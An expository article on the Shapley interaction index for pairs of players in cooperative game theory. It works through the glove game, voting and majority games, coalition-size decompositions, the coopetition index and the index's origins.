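# The Shapley interaction index for pairs of players

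## Cooperative games and the Shapley value

In cooperative game theory, the Shapley interaction index measures how much two players raise or lower each other's contributions to a group. It extends the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for assigning credit to each player individually. A positive index means that each of the two players contributes more, on average, when the other is present, and a negative index means that each contributes less. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) gave axioms for the index in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. Researchers have since used it in decisions with several criteria and to study predictive models, brains and social networks.

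### Games, coalitions and worth

Game theory has two branches. Non-cooperative theory models individual players and the moves open to them. Cooperative theory takes as given what every group of players can obtain, without modeling their moves, and studies what each player should get.

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N. Each subset is called a coalition, N itself is the grand coalition, and v(S) is the worth of S. The empty coalition has worth 0. The other worths can be any real numbers, so a coalition's worth may be negative, and it may fall when players join. A game with n players therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 numbers that can be chosen freely, or seven when there are three players.

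Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, read v(S) as the amount the members of S can be sure of winning whatever the outsiders do. A single number is enough only if the players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them to one another, as with money, and if threats that hurt the threatener matter little. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, described more general models in which a coalition has a set of possible payoffs, or in which outsiders can affect what it gets. The Shapley interaction index uses the simpler setting, in which each coalition has one number.

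Shapley's paper also contains the example that serves here throughout. Some players own one left glove each and others own one right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless, so the worth of a coalition is the number of pairs it can make up. In the smallest interesting version, the glove game, players 1 and 2 each own a left glove and player 3 owns a right glove. These are its eight worths:

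| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0 |
| {1} | 0 |
| {2} | 0 |
| {3} | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition T is v(T with i) − v(T), the change in worth when i joins T. Player 1 contributes 1 to the coalition {3}, because player 1's left glove completes the pair, and 0 to every other coalition. Player 3 contributes 1 to any coalition that has a left glove.

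### Averaging over the orders of arrival

Suppose the three owners sell their pair and have a dollar to divide. An obvious proposal is to pay each player what they add to the others, which is v(N) minus the worth of N without them. In the glove game, this gives players 1 and 2 nothing and player 3 the whole dollar. The payments add up to v(N), but the result is harsh, since player 3 would earn nothing without one of the other two. In most games the payments don't even add up to v(N), as Hart (1990) pointed out in *Advances in Value Theory*. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham gave an extreme case in *The Shapley Value*, in which the grand coalition is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Each of the n players adds 1 to the others, so the payments would total n, but there is only 1 to divide.

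One way round this is to let the players enter a room one at a time and pay each, on entry, their marginal contribution to those already inside. The payments always add up to v(N), because each is the change in the room's worth when a player enters, and that worth starts at zero and ends at v(N). But a player's payment depends on the order of entry. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* illustrate the unfairness with a bulk purchase, where the first buyers bear the set-up cost and the later ones get the discount. The Shapley value of player i, written φ_i, removes this dependence by averaging the player's payment over all n! orders, each equally likely.

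With three players there are only six orders, so the whole calculation for the glove game fits in a small table.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Player 3 completes a pair unless player 3 arrives first, which happens in two of the six orders. Player 1 completes a pair only when arriving second, after player 3.

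Shapley reached the same figures by considering which player arrives last. With probability 2/3 it is an owner of a left glove, who adds nothing because the other two players already have a pair. By symmetry, those two get half a dollar each on average. With probability 1/3 player 3 arrives last, and the left-glove owners get nothing. The two left-glove owners therefore get 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of a dollar together, or 1/6 each. The argument extends to any number of gloves. A lone owner on one side of the market gets 3/4 of a dollar when facing three owners on the other side, and about 0.89 when facing eight. The owners on the larger side always get something, but would get nothing if competition set the price.

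### The formula with weights

Listing every order quickly becomes impractical, since ten players can arrive in more than three million ways. But player i's marginal contribution depends only on the coalition T of players who arrived before i, not on the order in which they came, so we can group the orders by T.

Let T have t members, none of them i. The members of T can arrive in t! different orders. Then comes i, and after i the remaining n − t − 1 players can arrive in (n − t − 1)! orders. Hence i finds exactly T in t!(n − t − 1)! of the n! orders, and the average over orders becomes

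φ_i = Σ over T of [t!(n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)],

where T runs over all the coalitions that do not contain i, the empty one included. Nothing has changed except the bookkeeping. The fraction in front is the probability that i, arriving at random, finds precisely T in the room.

For three players the weight is 1/3 on the empty coalition, 1/6 on each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 on the coalition of both other players. In the glove game this gives

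φ_1 = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/6,

φ_3 = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3,

and φ_2 equals φ_1, because players 1 and 2 own the same kind of glove. The weights look lopsided, but there is a simple pattern in them. All the coalitions of a given size together have weight 1/n, since i is equally likely to arrive first, second or last, and coalitions of the same size share that weight equally. Very small and very large coalitions are few, so each of them counts for more than a coalition of middling size.

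### Four axioms

Shapley did not begin with arrivals. In *A value for n-person games*, the paper of 1953, the aim was to say what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, and three axioms were enough to settle the answer. Later authors usually list four, which Grabisch and Roubens state in this form:

- **Linearity:** the value of a sum of two games is the sum of their values, and multiplying every worth by a constant multiplies every value by that constant.
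- **Symmetry:** renaming the players changes nothing except the names on the values.
- **Dummy player:** a player i who adds exactly v(i), the worth of i alone, to every coalition has the value v(i).
- **Efficiency:** the values of all the players add up to v(N).

Serrano and others use a weaker dummy axiom, in which a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. With either version, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

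The proof uses unanimity games, which recur throughout this subject. In the unanimity game on a group T of players, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so by the dummy axiom they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to 1. Each member of T therefore gets 1 divided by the size of T. Every game can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity fixes the values in every game.

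Grabisch and Roubens use another derivation, by the game theorist Robert Weber, which shows what each axiom contributes. Linearity makes the value of i a weighted sum of worths. The dummy axiom turns it into a weighted sum of i's marginal contributions, with weights that add up to 1. Symmetry then makes the weight of a coalition depend only on its size t, and efficiency fixes that weight at t!(n − t − 1)!/n!. Without efficiency, other weights are possible. The best-known alternative, the Banzhaf value, gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. In the glove game, the players' Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to a quarter of a dollar more than the players have to share.

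Of the four, linearity is the hardest to defend as a principle of fairness. Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience with little normative content. According to the lecture notes, it is reasonable when the two games are separate services whose costs people share, or when they are possible states of the world and the worths are expected payoffs. It is doubtful when playing the combined game might lead people to behave in a way that neither game alone would. However, linearity need not be assumed, because it follows from other conditions. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, and the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

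### Two games with the same values

We can compare two games with three players. In the first, each player adds 1/3 to any coalition, so a coalition of s players is worth s/3. The second is the unanimity game, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all three players and 0 otherwise.

| | Each player adds 1/3 | Unanimity game |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of one player alone | 1/3 | 0 |
| Worth of any two players | 2/3 | 0 |
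| Worth of all three | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each player | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each player's Shapley value is 1/3 in both games, but it averages different contributions. In the additive game, where each player brings 1/3, a player contributes 1/3 in all six orders of arrival. In the unanimity game, the last player to arrive contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, and each player comes last in two of the six orders. If one player leaves, the other two still have 2/3 in the additive game but nothing in the unanimity game. In the opposite case to the unanimity game, any coalition with at least one member is worth 1. The first player to arrive then contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, so each player's value is again 1/3.

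Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since three values cannot carry all the information in seven worths. Grabisch and Roubens object that the Shapley value gives a player's average added worth but does not explain why that average is large or small. It may come from the player's own resources or from the other players they join, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whom to hire, whom to keep together or which of two suppliers to drop.

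Their remedy starts by comparing the worth of a pair of players with the sum of their individual worths. If the pair is worth more, the two have reason to cooperate; if it is worth less, they should stay apart; if the two are equal, they can act independently. This works for players 1 and 3 of the glove game, who are worth 1 together and 0 each alone, so they have reason to cooperate. It fails for players 1 and 2. Two left gloves are worth 0 both together and separately, so the comparison treats their owners as independent. But once player 3 joins, they are rivals, because either of them would add 1 and both together would also add only 1. In the unanimity game the comparison fails for every pair, because every pair and every single player is worth 0, although nobody can achieve anything without both of the others.

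Whether two players help or hinder each other can depend on who else is present, so a sound index for a pair has to average their joint effect over every coalition they might join, not just measure it when they are alone.

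## The joint effect of two players, averaged over coalitions

The difference v(ij) − v(i) − v(j), where v(ij) is the worth of the coalition {i, j}, measures the joint effect of players i and j only when no other players are present. The Shapley interaction index for two players, or pair index, is a weighted average of the corresponding differences when i and j join each coalition of other players.

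### The second difference

Let T be any coalition that contains neither i nor j. Player i alone would add v(T with i) − v(T) to it, and player j alone would add v(T with j) − v(T). If both joined, they would add v(T with i and j) − v(T). Subtracting the two separate contributions from the joint one leaves the second difference of i and j at T:

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

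When T is empty, this is the simple comparison v(ij) − v(i) − v(j), because the empty coalition has worth 0.

Grouping the same four terms differently gives

[v(T with i and j) − v(T with i)] − [v(T with j) − v(T)].

The first bracket is j's marginal contribution when i is present, and the other is j's marginal contribution when i is absent. The second difference is therefore the change that i's presence makes to j's marginal contribution. Swapping the two middle terms shows that it is also the change that j's presence makes to i's, so the two changes are equal even if the players are unequal in other ways. For example, player 3 of the glove game has four times the Shapley value of player 1, but if nobody else is present, each raises the other's marginal contribution from 0 to 1.

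Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, call the second difference the marginal interaction between i and j in the presence of T. It differs from the pair's joint contribution, v(T with i and j) − v(T). If i and j each add 10 to T whether or not the other is present, their joint contribution is 20 and their second difference is 0.

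In the glove game each pair has two second differences, one without the third player and one with.

| Pair | Third player absent | Third player present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

Without player 2, players 1 and 3 need each other to complete a pair. Once player 2 joins with a left glove, player 3 can complete a pair without player 1, so players 1 and 3 no longer affect each other's contributions. Players 1 and 2 don't affect each other's contributions until player 3 joins, and then either one makes the other unnecessary.

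In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it cannot, so the second difference is always 1, −1 or 0. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2025) describes the possible cases. The second difference is 1 if T can pass the bill only with both i and j, and −1 if T fails without them but either one would be enough. It is 0 in three quite different cases: T already has the votes, T falls short even with both players, or one player tips the vote while the other makes no difference.

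### The weights

The pair index, written I_ij, is

I_ij = Σ over T of [t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)],

where T runs over all the coalitions that contain neither i nor j, the empty one included, and t is the number of players in T.

The weights come from players arriving in random order, as they do for the Shapley value, except that i and j arrive together. The pair and the n − 2 other players can arrive in (n − 1)! orders. The t members of T can arrive before the pair in t! orders, and the remaining n − t − 2 players can arrive after it in (n − t − 2)! orders. If all orders are equally likely, the probability that exactly the members of T arrive before the pair is t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!, which is the weight of T.

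The tie affects the result. In a three-player game, a tied pair i and j finds the third player already present half the time, whereas if i and j arrived separately, the earlier of them would find the third player present only one time in three.

The pair is equally likely to come in any of the n − 1 places, so the coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/(n − 1). The formula gives the same total, since there are (n − 2)!/(t!(n − t − 2)!) coalitions of size t, and multiplying this number by the weight of each gives (n − 2)!/(n − 1)! = 1/(n − 1). Fujimoto and colleagues write the weight of each coalition as 1/(n − 1) divided by the number of coalitions of that size.

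With three players, T is either empty or consists of the third player, and each case has weight 1/2. The pair indices of the glove game are therefore

I_13 = I_23 = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2,

I_12 = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (−1) = −1/2.

With four players, the average for a pair runs over the four coalitions of the other two players, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Suppose player 4 joins the glove game with a second right glove, so that all four players together can make two pairs and are worth 2.

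| Which of the other two players are present | Weight | Second difference of 1 and 3 | Second difference of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1/6 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the second | 1/6 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

Now I_13 is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and I_12 is −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3. A left glove and a right glove complement each other more than in the three-player game, and the owners of the two left gloves compete less because there is a right glove for each of them.

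### What the sign means

Two players are complements on average if their pair index is positive and substitutes if it is negative. In work on multicriteria decisions, where the criteria are the players, the usual terms are synergy and redundancy. The index has the same units as worth, so doubling every worth doubles every pair index. In a voting game the index lies between −1 and 1, because every second difference does.

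The pair index separates three games in which every player has the Shapley value 1/3.

| Game with three players | Second difference, third player absent | Second difference, third player present | Pair index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player adds 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one is enough | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |

In some games a pair's second difference never changes sign across coalitions, so averaging cannot cancel positive values against negative ones. A game is convex if v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for any two coalitions A and B. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this is equivalent to every second difference being at least 0. A player's marginal contribution then never falls as the coalition grows, and every pair index is at least 0 because it is an average of these differences. The unanimity game is convex, but the glove game is not, because players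 1 and 2 have a second difference of −1.

Two players with a negative index can still gain by merging. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio give an example with five voters, in which the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {3, 5}. Voter 4 can make a difference only if 1 and 5 are both present, and then voter 3 would do just as well, because 3 and 5 can win together. The second difference for voters 3 and 4 is thus −1 when T is {1, 5} or {1, 2, 5}, and 0 otherwise. These two coalitions have weights 1/12 and 1/4, so the pair index is −1/3. Acting separately, voters 3 and 4 have Shapley values of 1/3 and 1/12, or 5/12 together. If a single player replaced them both, that player's value would be 7/12. They would gain 1/6 at the expense of the other three voters, even though neither makes the other more useful to any coalition. The pair index measures whether each player makes the other's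 contribution larger or smaller within the existing game, so it is a poor guide to whether they should form an alliance before the game starts.

### When opposite effects cancel

A pair index of 0 means that two players do not interact on average, though they may still interact in particular coalitions. In the three-player majority game, for example, a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two members and 0 otherwise. If the third player is absent, the other two need each other to form a majority, and their second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the third player is present, either of them is enough to form a majority, and their second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Both cases have weight 1/2, so the index is 0 for every pair. An additive game also has pair indices of 0, but there each player contributes the same amount to every coalition.

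*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) uses this game to show how much the answer depends on the weights. Suppose the third player joins with probability p, independently of the others. The expected second difference of the other two is then (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p, which falls from 1 when the third player never joins to −1 when the third player always joins, and is 0 only at p = 1/2. Anyone who knows that the third member of a committee nearly always votes yes should therefore treat the other two as substitutes, even though their pair index is 0.

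The cancellation also occurs with more than three players. In a committee of n members where a bill needs k votes, the second difference of any two members is 1 if exactly k − 2 of the others are in favor, because both members are then needed. It is −1 if exactly k − 1 of the others are in favor, because one more vote is enough. At all other sizes it is 0. Since each size has the same total weight, the two effects cancel whenever both sizes are possible, that is, for every quota from 2 to n − 1. A committee of nine that needs five votes has pair indices of 0, and so does one that needs eight. If all nine votes are needed, the pair indices are 1/8, because the seven other members are too few for one more vote to be enough.

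Aleandri and Dall'Aglio found the same balance in the apex game, a standard example of very unequal power. One large player, the apex, wins with any small player, and the small players can win without the apex only if they all join together. Two small players are rivals when the apex is the only other player present, and they need each other when every other small player is present but the apex is not. These two situations have equal weights, so the pair's index is 0. For the apex and a small player, the second difference is 1 if nobody else is present and −1 if everybody else is, and these also cancel. Every pair therefore has an index of 0, although at some coalitions it interacts as strongly as a voting game allows.

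### Breaking the index down by coalition size

One way to see what the average hides is to stop before the last step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, define I^(m)_ij as the plain average of the second differences of i and j over all the coalitions T with exactly m members. Because each size has total weight 1/(n − 1), the pair index is the plain average of these n − 1 components:

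I_ij = [I^(0)_ij + I^(1)_ij + … + I^(n−2)_ij] / (n − 1).

In the three-player majority game, the components of every pair are 1 and −1. In the glove game, they are 1 and 0 for the pair of players 1 and 3, and 0 and −1 for the pair of players 1 and 2.

Zhang and colleagues used the components to study neural networks that classify images. The players are the pixels or regions of an image, and the worth of a coalition is the network's output when only those parts are visible. Components with small m measure the joint effect of two parts when few others are visible, and components with large m measure it when most of the image is visible. In their example, the joint effect of a pair of eyes on the network's output may depend on how much of the surrounding face is visible.

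The components also have a use within the theory, because they connect pair effects with individual contributions. Let φ^(m)_i be player i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of m players. Zhang and colleagues state that when m goes up by one, this average changes by the mean of i's pair components at size m:

φ^(m+1)_i − φ^(m)_i = the average of I^(m)_ij over all the other players j.

In the glove game, player 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1/2 on average to a coalition of one other player, and 0 to the coalition of both other players. The change from the first value to the second is 1/2, which is the average of player 1's components at size 0: 0 with player 2 and 1 with player 3. The change from the second to the third is −1/2, which is the average of the components at size 1: −1 with player 2 and 0 with player 3.

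Adding up all the changes, from the empty coalition to the coalition of everyone else, leaves only the first and last terms. Player i's pair indices therefore add up to

[v(N) − v(N without i)] − v(i),

which is what i adds to all the others minus what i is worth alone. For player 3 of the glove game the sum is 1/2 + 1/2, and the difference is 1 − 0.

This identity also explains why majority games have pair indices of 0. If all the players are interchangeable, a player's n − 1 pair indices are equal, so each is the difference above divided by n − 1. A committee member adds nothing when all the others are in favor and is worth nothing alone, so the difference is 0. In a game of interchangeable players, the pair index therefore depends only on the worth of coalitions of 1, n − 1 and n players, and not on the sizes in between, where majority votes are decided.

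Breaking the index down by coalition size recovers most of what averaging loses, but positive and negative effects can still cancel among coalitions of the same size. In the four-player apex game, for example, the second difference for two small players is −1 when T consists of the apex and 1 when T consists of the third small player. Both coalitions have one member, so the component at size 1 is 0. The components at sizes 0 and 2 are also 0, so only the individual second differences show that these two players interact.

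### Groups of three or more

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio's coopetition index, named for cooperation and competition, is a more recent measure for voting games. For two players, the version with Shapley's weights is identical to the pair index. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio accept the pair index as a measure of whether two voters help or hinder each other. They depart from it only for larger groups, where the usual extension gives values that do not fit this interpretation.

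The extension to three players i, j and k takes the second difference of i and j with k present and subtracts their second difference with k absent. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio compare three games among players 1, 2 and 3, plus a fourth player who never changes a coalition's value.

| What it takes to win | Second difference of 1 and 2 without 3 | With 3 | Interaction index of the three | Coopetition index of the three |
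|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three players | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of them | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Any one of them | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction index of three players is 1 both when they depend on one another completely and when each can do without the others. It correctly measures how the third player changes the joint effect of the first two, since that effect rises by 1 in both games. But it cannot be used to place the three players on a scale from rivalry to cooperation.

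To obtain such a scale, Aleandri and Dall'Aglio split the group into two blocks, A and B, and take the second difference, v(T with A and B) − v(T with A) − v(T with B) + v(T). The index averages this over the possible splits and over the coalitions T outside the group. In the version with Shapley's weights, the members of the group arrive consecutively, and at a randomly chosen moment those who have entered form one block and the rest form the other. Two players can be split in only one way, so the index for a pair is unchanged.

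The result is never larger in absolute value than the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. Dividing it by that value gives a ratio between −1 and 1, which allows comparisons between groups of different size and power. For voters 3 and 4 in the five-voter example, the ratio is −1/3 divided by 7/12, or −4/7.

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio applied both measures to the Spanish Congress elected in December 2015, in which no party was near the 176 seats needed for a majority. They counted a coalition as winning only if parties connected by political affinity held that many seats. The Socialists (PSOE) and the center-right party Ciudadanos had an index of 0.083 and a ratio of 0.125. PSOE and two left-wing parties, Podemos and Unidad Popular, scored higher on both, with 0.111 and 0.289. Flores, Molina and Tejada had earlier found the alliance with Ciudadanos more promising, judging by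 the group's power and its gain from merging. The talks failed and Spain voted again, so neither ranking could be checked against events.

The paper that introduced the coopetition index does not identify axioms that single it out, and it concedes a referee's objection that splitting a group into only two blocks ignores rivalries among three or more factions. For groups of more than two players, the interaction index suits questions about the effect that appears only when all the members are considered together, and the coopetition index suits questions about whether the group would tend to hold together.

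### Origins

The pair index has two independent origins, in game theory and in the study of decisions with several criteria. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced a function that extends a game to players who take part with some probability. According to Marichal and Mathonet, Owen also defined the "co-value" of two players there, as an average of their second differences. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the same formula, including its weights, to the fifth section of that paper and call it probably the first attempt to measure interaction among players. That attempt concerned superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining. The review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) also credits Owen, and describes the index as the synergy that two players can expect when they join a random coalition.

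The idea attracted little notice. Two decades later, Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda arrived at the same formula from multiattribute utility theory, which studies how people combine several criteria into one judgment. They presented it in Japanese at a symposium on fuzzy systems in Sapporo in May 1993. Their players were criteria, such as the subjects a school grades, and the worth of a coalition was the importance of that set of criteria. In *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch introduced their index to operations researchers in Europe, with the weights t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! and the interpretation of negative values as redundancy and positive values as synergy. In 1997 he extended it to groups of any size, with the index of a single player equal to the Shapley value.

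When Grabisch and Roubens brought the index into game theory two years later, they wrote that, as far as they knew, "the notion of interaction has never been considered in cooperative game theory." They cite Owen's 1972 paper only for the multilinear extension.

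## A player's Shapley value with and without the partner

The pair index I_ij equals player i's Shapley value in the game where j is always present minus i's Shapley value in the game where j never takes part. Grabisch and Roubens extended this property to larger groups and made it an axiom, but for two players it follows from the index's formula in a few lines.

### The two games and the proof

Both games have the same n − 1 players, everyone except j. In the game without j, a coalition S keeps its worth v(S). In the game with j present, every coalition already includes j, and S is worth v(S with j) − v(j).

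The subtraction is there because the empty coalition must have worth 0. Suppose that player 3 of the glove game could sell an odd right glove for ten cents. With player 3 already in the room, the worths would start at 0.10 for nobody else and rise to 1 for player 1. After the subtraction they are 0 and 0.90. Player 1 adds 0.90 either way, and the same is true in general, because v(j) cancels in every marginal contribution:

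[v(T with i and j) − v(j)] − [v(T with j) − v(j)] = v(T with i and j) − v(T with j).

Since a Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, the subtraction cannot change it.

Each game has n − 1 players, so the weights in player i's Shapley value are the usual ones with n − 1 in place of n. A coalition T that contains neither i nor j has the weight

w(T) = t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!

in both games, and the two values are

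φ_i without j = Σ over T of w(T) × [v(T with i) − v(T)],

φ_i in the presence of j = Σ over T of w(T) × [v(T with i and j) − v(T with j)].

Subtracting player i's value without j from its value in the presence of j leaves, for each T, w(T) times the second difference of i and j at T. The pair index uses the same weights, so the sum over T is I_ij.

Swapping i and j gives the same number, since the second difference is symmetric in i and j and w(T) depends only on the size of T. This equality is less obvious from the Shapley values, because the swap replaces both games with different ones. The glove game is an example.

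| Player | Partner | Value without the partner | Value in the presence of the partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

Without player 3 there is no right glove, so player 1 gets nothing. With player 3 present, either left glove completes a pair, so players 1 and 2 get half a dollar each. Without player 1, player 3 splits the dollar evenly with player 2. With player 1 present, player 3 completes a pair without player 2's help and gets the whole dollar. Player 3's values are higher than player 1's, but each player's value rises by 1/2 when the other is present.

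The last row covers the two rivals, players 1 and 2. Without player 2, player 1 splits the dollar with player 3. When player 2 is always present, player 3 can already use player 2's left glove, so player 1 adds nothing to any coalition.

The two values are also averages over arrival orders. If j arrives first, every other player joins a coalition that already contains j, so i's value in the presence of j is i's average marginal contribution over the orders in which j comes first. If j arrives last, no other player's marginal contribution depends on j, so i's value without j is the average over the orders in which j comes last. The pair index is the first average minus the second. In the glove game, player 1 contributes 1 in one of the two orders that begin with player 3 and nothing in the two that end with player 3, so the index for players 1 and 3 is again 1/2.

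### The merged player

A related identity replaces i and j with a single merged player [ij], who brings both of them into a coalition or neither. It is

I_ij = φ_[ij] − φ_i without j − φ_j without i,

where φ_[ij] is the merged player's Shapley value. The merged game also has n − 1 players, so

φ_[ij] = Σ over T of w(T) × [v(T with i and j) − v(T)].

Subtracting the other two values removes v(T with i) − v(T) and v(T with j) − v(T) from each bracket and leaves the second difference, weighted by w(T).

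If players 1 and 2 of the glove game merge, the merged player holds both left gloves and gets 1/2, as does player 3. Player 1 without player 2 also gets 1/2, as does player 2 without player 1, so the index is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2. If players 1 and 3 merge, they own a complete pair and get the whole dollar. Player 1 without player 3 gets 0 and player 3 without player 1 gets 1/2, so the index is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

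Grabisch and Roubens started from this identity when they looked for a rule to connect interaction with individual values. They reasoned that the merged player's value should be the sum of i's value when j is absent, j's value when i is absent, and an interaction term that is positive if cooperation is profitable and negative if it is harmful. The comparison is unusual because the two individual values come from different games. Player 1 can earn 1/2 only when player 2 is absent, and vice versa, so they can never both earn 1/2 in the same game.

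### What changes when a player leaves

The interaction index of a pair can differ from the removal effect, which is φ_i in the full game minus φ_i in the game without j. For players 1 and 2, the index is −1/2, but the removal effect is 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3, so player 1 gains 1/3 of a dollar if player 2 leaves. For players 1 and 3, the index is 1/2 and the removal effect is 1/6 − 0 = 1/6.

The two measures differ because in the full game j is not always there when i arrives. To see by how much, split the coalitions that i may find on arrival into those without j and those with j. Then

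φ_i = Σ over T of a(T) × [v(T with i) − v(T)] + Σ over T of b(T) × [v(T with i and j) − v(T with j)],

where T again contains neither player. The Shapley weights of T and of T with j are

a(T) = t!(n − t − 1)! / n! and b(T) = (t + 1)!(n − t − 2)! / n!.

Both contain the factor t!(n − t − 2)!/n!, which a(T) multiplies by n − t − 1 and b(T) by t + 1. These two numbers add up to n, so a(T) + b(T) = w(T). We can therefore write the value without j with the weight a(T) + b(T) on each v(T with i) − v(T). When we subtract it from φ_i, the terms with a(T) cancel, and

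removal effect = Σ over T of [(t + 1)!(n − t − 2)! / n!] × second difference of i and j at T.

The weight b(T) equals w(T) × (t + 1)/n. The factor (t + 1)/n is the probability that j is ahead of i when j joins a line of all the other players in which only the t members of T are ahead of i. Player j is equally likely to take any of the n places in this line, and t + 1 of them are ahead of i. Removing j can change i's payment only if j is ahead of i.

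The removal effect gives more weight to larger coalitions, while the pair index weights all sizes equally. Coalitions of size t have a total weight of (t + 1)/(n(n − 1)) in the removal effect and 1/(n − 1) in the pair index. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/90 in the removal effect and the coalition of all eight other players has 9/90, while both have 1/9 in the pair index. The removal weights sum to 1/2 over all sizes because j arrives before i in half of all orders.

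In the glove game, a pair's second difference has weight 1/6 when the remaining player is absent and 1/3 when that player is present. For players 1 and 3, the second differences are 1 and 0, so the weighted sum is 1/6. For players 1 and 2, they are 0 and −1, so the sum is −1/3.

In *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus and Takeng (2024) used the total of 1/2 to compare rules. If the second difference of two players is the same number at every coalition, each player's presence raises the other's value by half that number, and the pair index equals the full number. Casajus and Takeng justify the half by noting that a joint effect belongs equally to both players.

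### From absence to certain presence

The full game lies between the two games that define the pair index. Moving from the game without j to the full game changes i's value by the removal effect. Moving on to the game in the presence of j changes it again, by the gain from making j's presence certain. The pair index is the sum of the two changes:

I_ij = [φ_i − φ_i without j] + [φ_i in the presence of j − φ_i].

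The gain from certain presence is also a weighted sum of second differences, with weights a(T) = w(T) × (n − t − 1)/n. These add up to 1/2 as well, but more of the weight falls on small coalitions, because certain presence matters only in the orders where j would otherwise come after i, and that is more likely when few players are ahead of i.

| Player and partner | Value without the partner | Value in the full game | Value in the presence of the partner | Removal effect | Gain from certain presence | Pair index |
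|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove game, 1 and 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Glove game, 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| Three-player majority, any pair | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

In the three-player majority game, every pair's index is 0, yet each player's Shapley value would rise by 1/6 if another player left, because the remaining two would share the power equally.

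The removal effect and the pair index can have opposite signs. For example, three players might be worth 0 alone, 3 in any pair and 4 all together. Each then has a Shapley value of 4/3. If one leaves, the other two share 3 and get 3/2 each, so the removal effect is 4/3 − 3/2 = −1/6. If one is always present, each of the others adds 3 alone and the two add 4 together, so each gets 2. The pair index is therefore 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. The players are complements on average, but each would get more if one of the others left.

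With the Banzhaf value, which gives all coalitions equal weight, confusing the removal effect with the interaction index would be almost harmless. Casajus and Takeng's formula for the removal effect weights every second difference by 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, while Grabisch and Roubens's Banzhaf interaction index for a pair uses 1/2ⁿ⁻². The removal effect is therefore always half the index and has the same sign.

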